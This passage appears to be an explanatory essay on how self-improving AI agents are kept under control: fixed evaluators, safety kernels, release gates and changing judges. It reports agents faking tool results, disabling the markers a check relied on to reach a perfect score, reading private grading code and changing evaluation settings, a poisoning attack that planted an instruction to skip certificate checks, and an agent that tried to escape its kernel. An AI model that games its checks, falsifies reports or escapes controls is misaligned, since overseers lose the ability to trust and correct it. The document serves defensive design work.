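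A side experiment showed how an agent can defeat a check without changing the check itself. The language model sometimes faked tool use by writing out a command and an invented result, such as a list of passed tests. To catch this, the researchers had the agent's software put special markers around every real tool call. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model had imitated a call.

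Each agent received a score from 0 to 2. One reached 1.67 with real improvements, such as removing invented results from the text. Another reached 2 after only two changes, but it had stopped its software from writing the markers that the check looked for, against its instructions.

The agents could not see or edit the scoring functions. Zhang and colleagues hid these functions because agents cheated more often when they could read them. But the scoring depended on a record of tool calls that the agent's own code produced. A safer design would record the calls in the software that runs the commands, where the agent cannot alter them.

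### Agents that rewrite how they improve

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change their instructions on how to improve. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. Each hyperagent has one part that does the task and another that proposes improvements, and it may rewrite both.

In one task, the best hyperagents correctly predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper for 71% of test papers, compared with 63% for an existing AI reviewer. When the researchers kept the improving part fixed, the typical result was 0%. The starting agent also scored 0% because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from learning the format.

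A second experiment is better evidence that the improving part itself got better. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had trained on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, gave them the new task of grading mathematics solutions, and froze the improving part. After 50 rounds, it had raised the score from 0% to 63%, while the original improving part had not raised it at all.

The agents could not change the evaluator, the tasks, the language model, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which agents to develop. These restrictions were partly for safety and partly to stop agents from gaming the evaluation. Zhang and colleagues point out that hiding the final test prevents leaks but doesn't stop an agent from gaming its training score.

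A fixed evaluator doesn't prevent an agent from learning unsafe behavior. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes an attack on Hyperagents in which Roesner and Kohno (2026) added tasks that used self-signed security certificates. This led the part of the agent that makes improvements to write a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on tasks without the attack.

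### A fixed judge with harder tasks

In mathematics, designers can keep the proof checker fixed while letting the tests change. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite their prompts, tools and methods for proving theorems, but not the components that verify proofs, calculate scores and manage the benchmark.

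The agents work close to the scoring code, so the system ignores their claims of success. It rechecks every proof with a trusted copy of Lean, runs the agent's code in a separate process on a copy of its files, and undoes or rejects any change to the protected files. It also rejects proofs that contain certain Lean commands, so that an agent can't swap in an easier theorem.

Fixed rules determine when the benchmark gets harder. If the best agent solves more than 30% of the 76 tasks, the system replaces up to six tasks that every agent in that round solved. The new tasks are harder only if the best agent has solved at least 70% of the tasks at the current level.

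Scores on the old and new benchmarks aren't directly comparable, so the system retests the best agent on the new one. Suppose that agent solves 40% of the old tasks and 32% of the new ones. The system then multiplies scores on the new benchmark by 40/32, or 1.25, so another agent that solves 36% of the new tasks gets an adjusted score of 45%.

On 244 separate problems, the first agent solved 12.7% and the best later agent solved 45.1%. The best agent from a run with a fixed benchmark solved 32.0%. The comparison favours the changing benchmark, because the researchers tested nine agents from that run and only two from the run with the fixed benchmark. They did each run only once, so chance could explain part of the difference. The experiment shows that agents can improve a lot under a judge they can't change, but it is weaker evidence about how much the harder tasks helped.

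### A kernel the agent can't reach

Many controls on AI agents run inside the agent's own program. In Python, a program can replace code that it has already loaded, so an agent that can run code could swap a safety check for one that approves everything. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, argue that any control the agent can reach in this way is only a request for its cooperation. Their kernel, a safety core for agents, has four features:

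- It runs as a separate program that the agent can't modify.
- Every action with real consequences has to pass through it, because the agent has no other route.
- If the kernel doesn't respond or its answer is invalid, the action doesn't happen. The agent won't even start without it.
- It logs each approval, and outsiders can check the log with a key that the kernel can't forge.

Dobrin and Chmiel tested the kernel on a copy of their company's self-improving system, to which they added an agent whose goal was to escape. The agent attempted 1,000 changes. The kernel blocked all 704 that targeted the safety core and allowed the 296 that didn't. After the operators used the kill switch, the kernel blocked another 300 changes, including 91 harmless ones.

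If the 704 attempts were independent samples of the attacks the kernel would face, their true success rate would probably be below about 0.4%. But a real attacker looks for a method that works and then repeats it. Dobrin and Chmiel say the result covers only the kinds of attack they tested. They also assumed that the agent couldn't read the operators' signing key, and they didn't confirm what happened to changes after the kernel approved them.

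"Unfireable" means that the agent can't remove the kernel. Its operators can still change it, and they have already moved the whole program from Python to Rust. They accepted the new version after its output matched the old version's byte for byte on 1,000 test requests, apart from four fields such as timestamps. The new version also rejected the same 17 kinds of attack.

After the switch, a daily test ran 570 requests against the live system and found nine differences from the old version on its first run. Some were mistakes in the tests, but others were changed decisions and checks that ran in a different order. Earlier tests had missed them because they used only a sample of the requests. Matching the old version exactly also preserves any mistakes in it.

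Dobrin and Chmiel also proved that one function in the Rust version refuses requests for a set time after the kernel stops responding. This function has only 12 possible input combinations. The proof doesn't show that the kernel makes the right decision when it does respond.

### One core through six releases

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* tests whether a core can stay the same while the system around it grows. The main rule is that every action needs a single-use token, which the core issues only after approving that action. The developer checked this rule in all 291 states of a small model of the system. The checker also had to find the fault in deliberately broken models, where it found a four-step way around the core.

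The agent can propose changes to its policy rules, but it has no way to express a change to the parts that judge those proposals. Changes that make the policy stricter can take effect automatically if they pass the tests, while changes that loosen it need a person's approval. In one example, the agent lowered the risk score at which the system notifies someone from 0.80 to 0.59.

Software has to correctly identify which changes make the rules stricter, which can be harder than it looks. In Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel, one kind of rule allows everything if all its patterns are deleted, so shortening the list can make the rule much looser.

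Over six further releases, the system gained memory, parallel tools, teams of agents and the ability to improve its own performance. The original six safety rules stayed the same, while the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563. One release added three new abilities without needing a new rule.

This is good evidence that a small standard can remain useful as a system grows, but weaker evidence that the running system always obeyed the standard. Checking the same 291-state model will give the same result however much the real system changes, so the developer also replays records of the system's actions through the model. The million records in the reported test were synthetic, and the developer wrote all the tests. The developer acknowledges this and plans to invite attacks from outsiders.

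### Evaluators that improve with the agent

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let the evaluator change too. Their system builds on the same kind of self-editing agents and works in stages:

1. One evaluator judges all the agents and stays frozen for the whole stage.
2. Meanwhile, the system develops rival evaluators and scores them on a fixed set of cases that people or objective tests have labelled.
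3. At the end of the stage, a rival takes over only if it has a better score on those cases, based on a cautious estimate.
4. The system deletes the scores that depended on the old evaluator, so that the next stage doesn't mix two standards.

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the best agent solved 82.1% of the test tasks when the evaluator changed and 75.0% when it stayed fixed. Both systems also used the benchmark's own tests, so the changing evaluator was an extra source of feedback.

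The system also wrote research papers, which have no objective test. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of its papers, compared with 21.8% of those the fixed-evaluator system wrote at a similar cost. No human reviewers took part, so the result doesn't show that people would have preferred the papers.

The method limits how much worse a new evaluator can be. If each evaluator's estimated score is within two points of its true score, the winner's true score is at most four points below the best candidate's. These losses can't add up if every earlier evaluator remains a candidate. A gate should compare a new core with every approved version for the same reason.

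The labelled cases don't change, and the system reuses them at every stage. Evaluators could learn the quirks of these cases, and their scores on old cases may be a poor predictor of how well they will handle a much more capable agent.

A safety core would also need more separation than this system has. On DeepSWE, 83% of the accepted changes affected code that the programming agent shared with its reviewer. This is efficient because one improvement helps both, but one mistake can also weaken the agent and the reviewer that is supposed to catch it.

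### Who can change what

| System | The agent may rewrite | Only people may change | Nobody changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gödel machine | All its software, with a proof | The starting goal and axioms | The hardware |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its prompts, tools and workflow | The language model, benchmark and selection procedure | Nothing |
| Hyperagents | The same, plus how it improves | The language model, evaluator, tasks and selection procedure | Nothing |
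| Lean proof agents | Their prompts, tools and proof methods | The scoring code and the rules for changing the benchmark | The requirement that Lean accepts the proof |
| Unfireable Safety Kernel | Parts outside the core | The kernel and its policies | Nothing |
| Falsifiable Release Gates | Its policy rules, if the change is stricter, and its own methods | Looser policy rules and the judging code | The six safety rules |
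| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Its own code and its evaluators | The labelled cases and the scoring software | Nothing |

The last column is nearly empty because most of these designs keep parts fixed only while the agent is running, and people can change them for the next run. The only permanent parts of the software in these designs are standards.

A part is fixed only if the agent can't reach it. In *AI #195* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's account of how five of its agents ran commands on the company's research computers in July 2026, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

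### Should the evaluator change?

Iacob and colleagues argue that agents can't get far beyond what a fixed evaluation measures. Some tasks have no benchmark, and on others agents eventually get nearly everything right or learn to game the test. Changing an evaluator can also correct a bias. In their fixed-evaluator system, the AI reviewer accepted AI-written papers up to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. They rewarded later reviewers for rejecting the AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted, which produced a reviewer that accepted both kinds at similar rates.

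But this correction also changed the standard, because it treated all of those accepted papers as mistakes, whether or not they were good. The new reviewer agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time, less often than the more lenient one did. That may be a sensible trade for a paper reviewer, but in a safety core, people should make that decision rather than an automatic search.

Zhang and colleagues, who built Hyperagents, also want agents to eventually be able to change the evaluation process. They accept that keeping it fixed makes experiments safer and more stable, but see this as a limit on self-improvement.

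Dobrin and Chmiel start from the opposite concern. They want people to keep control even if the AI system is deceptive or more capable than its supervisors, so they put the control where it works regardless of what the agent wants. The developer of the release gates adds that an agent can't change the standards it is judged by if it has never controlled them.

The two sides are mostly discussing different components. A kernel controls what an agent may do, and an evaluator determines which version of the agent is better. A system can permanently limit which files an agent may write and still improve the evaluator that rates the agent's code. Li and colleagues also point out that mathematics has a fixed test of correctness, so they only need to change the difficulty of the tasks.

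The disagreement matters when the core has to make an open judgement, such as whether an agent's report is honest. A fixed judge falls behind as agents improve, but replacing it safely requires labelled cases that people trust. Iacob and colleagues could use papers' acceptance or rejection as labels. Reports known to be honest or dishonest are much harder to collect, especially from agents that are better at deceiving people than those that wrote the earlier examples.

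### Scoring the same candidates twice

If the agent and the evaluator both change, a higher score could come from either. Suppose the score rises from 50 to 62 after both change, but the new evaluator gives the old agent 60. Then only two of the 12 points come from a better agent.

The comparison from *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, in which both evaluators and a protected reference judge the same frozen updates, gives more detail. In this invented example, a company has 400 candidates. The two evaluators agree on 360, and people investigate the other 40:

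| Change in decision | Number | Good updates | Bad updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The old evaluator rejected it, the new one accepts it | 28 | 9 | 19 |
| The old evaluator accepted it, the new one rejects it | 12 | 10 | 2 |

The new evaluator is right about 11 of these updates and the old one is right about 29, a gap that would be very unlikely if the two were equally good. The new evaluator accepts more updates overall, so the agent would seem to improve faster, but most of the extra updates are bad. The company should keep the old evaluator.

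This check requires people to review only 40 candidates instead of 400, but it misses mistakes that both evaluators make. The company should therefore also review a random sample of the 360 decisions on which the evaluators agree, and any that conflict with the protected reference. The set should include updates from the newest agent.

The scaling method for the Lean agents' benchmark is a simpler form of this comparison that uses one agent instead of a set of candidates. If that agent happens to do unusually badly on the new tasks, the system will overestimate the other agents' scores. A larger frozen set reduces this risk.

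### Dividing a coding agent into parts

A company that uses one AI agent to write software could combine these approaches like this:

| Part | How it changes |
| --- | --- |
| The rules: write only to the project folder, use no network connection, stay within the daily budget | Fixed |
| The root proof checker, the signing keys and the off switch | Fixed |
| The planted faults, the frozen candidates and the log of tool calls | Fixed for the agent, though people can add new cases |
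| The program that checks each command against the rules | By proof |
| The program that restores the project to an earlier state | By proof |
| The AI judge that looks for back doors | By strict tests |
| The AI judge that checks whether reports are honest | By strict tests and human review |
| The agent's model, prompts, tools and notes | By lighter tests |

The fixed parts run on a separate computer that the agent can't access. People can still change them, but the agent has no part in that decision.

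Suppose the command checker blocks every script because it can't tell which files a script will write to. The agent may propose a new checker that understands simple scripts, along with a proof that every command it allows writes only to the project folder. The root checker verifies the proof, and people confirm that it uses the original rule. This is a much smaller version of the svenvs approach.

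People also have to check the proof's model of the file system. A path inside the project folder can link to a file outside it. If the model leaves out links, the new checker can allow a write outside the folder even if the proof is correct.

The company uses test results to decide whether to upgrade the judge that looks for back doors. Suppose it plans 20 upgrades and tolerates a 5% risk of ever approving a judge that is more than two percentage points worse than an approved version. Each upgrade test can then have a false acceptance rate of 0.25%. If the current judge catches 95% of planted faults, the company needs about 3,200 faults per version to have an 80% chance of accepting an equally good judge in one comparison. It needs more if it compares the new judge with every approved version. The company also scores the frozen candidates with both judges before switching.

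Asking the judge an easier question, as DoppelVet does, can sometimes make it unnecessary to replace the judge, but the new arrangement should still be tested on the planted faults.

The judge of reports is the hardest part to upgrade. The company can plant false statements in some reports as test cases, such as a claim that tests passed when the log shows they never ran. It can also compare such claims with the log automatically, which turns part of the judging into a limit check. People have to review the rest, so the agent can't produce more reports than they have time to check.

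For the agent's own parts, a limit on the share of bad updates may be enough, without a total risk budget like SEA's. But the company still needs better tests than the ones that come with the software. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* reports an experiment in which a project's existing tests rejected only 25.3% of the revisions that changed an agent's behaviour. Tests from an automatic search rejected 59.9%, but wrongly rejected 4% of the revisions that left the behaviour unchanged.

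Finally, suppose the agent asks for a web browser to read documentation. No proof or test in the table is enough to approve this, because browsing would break the rule against network connections. People could refuse, or they could put a saved copy of the documentation in the project folder, which requires no rule changes.
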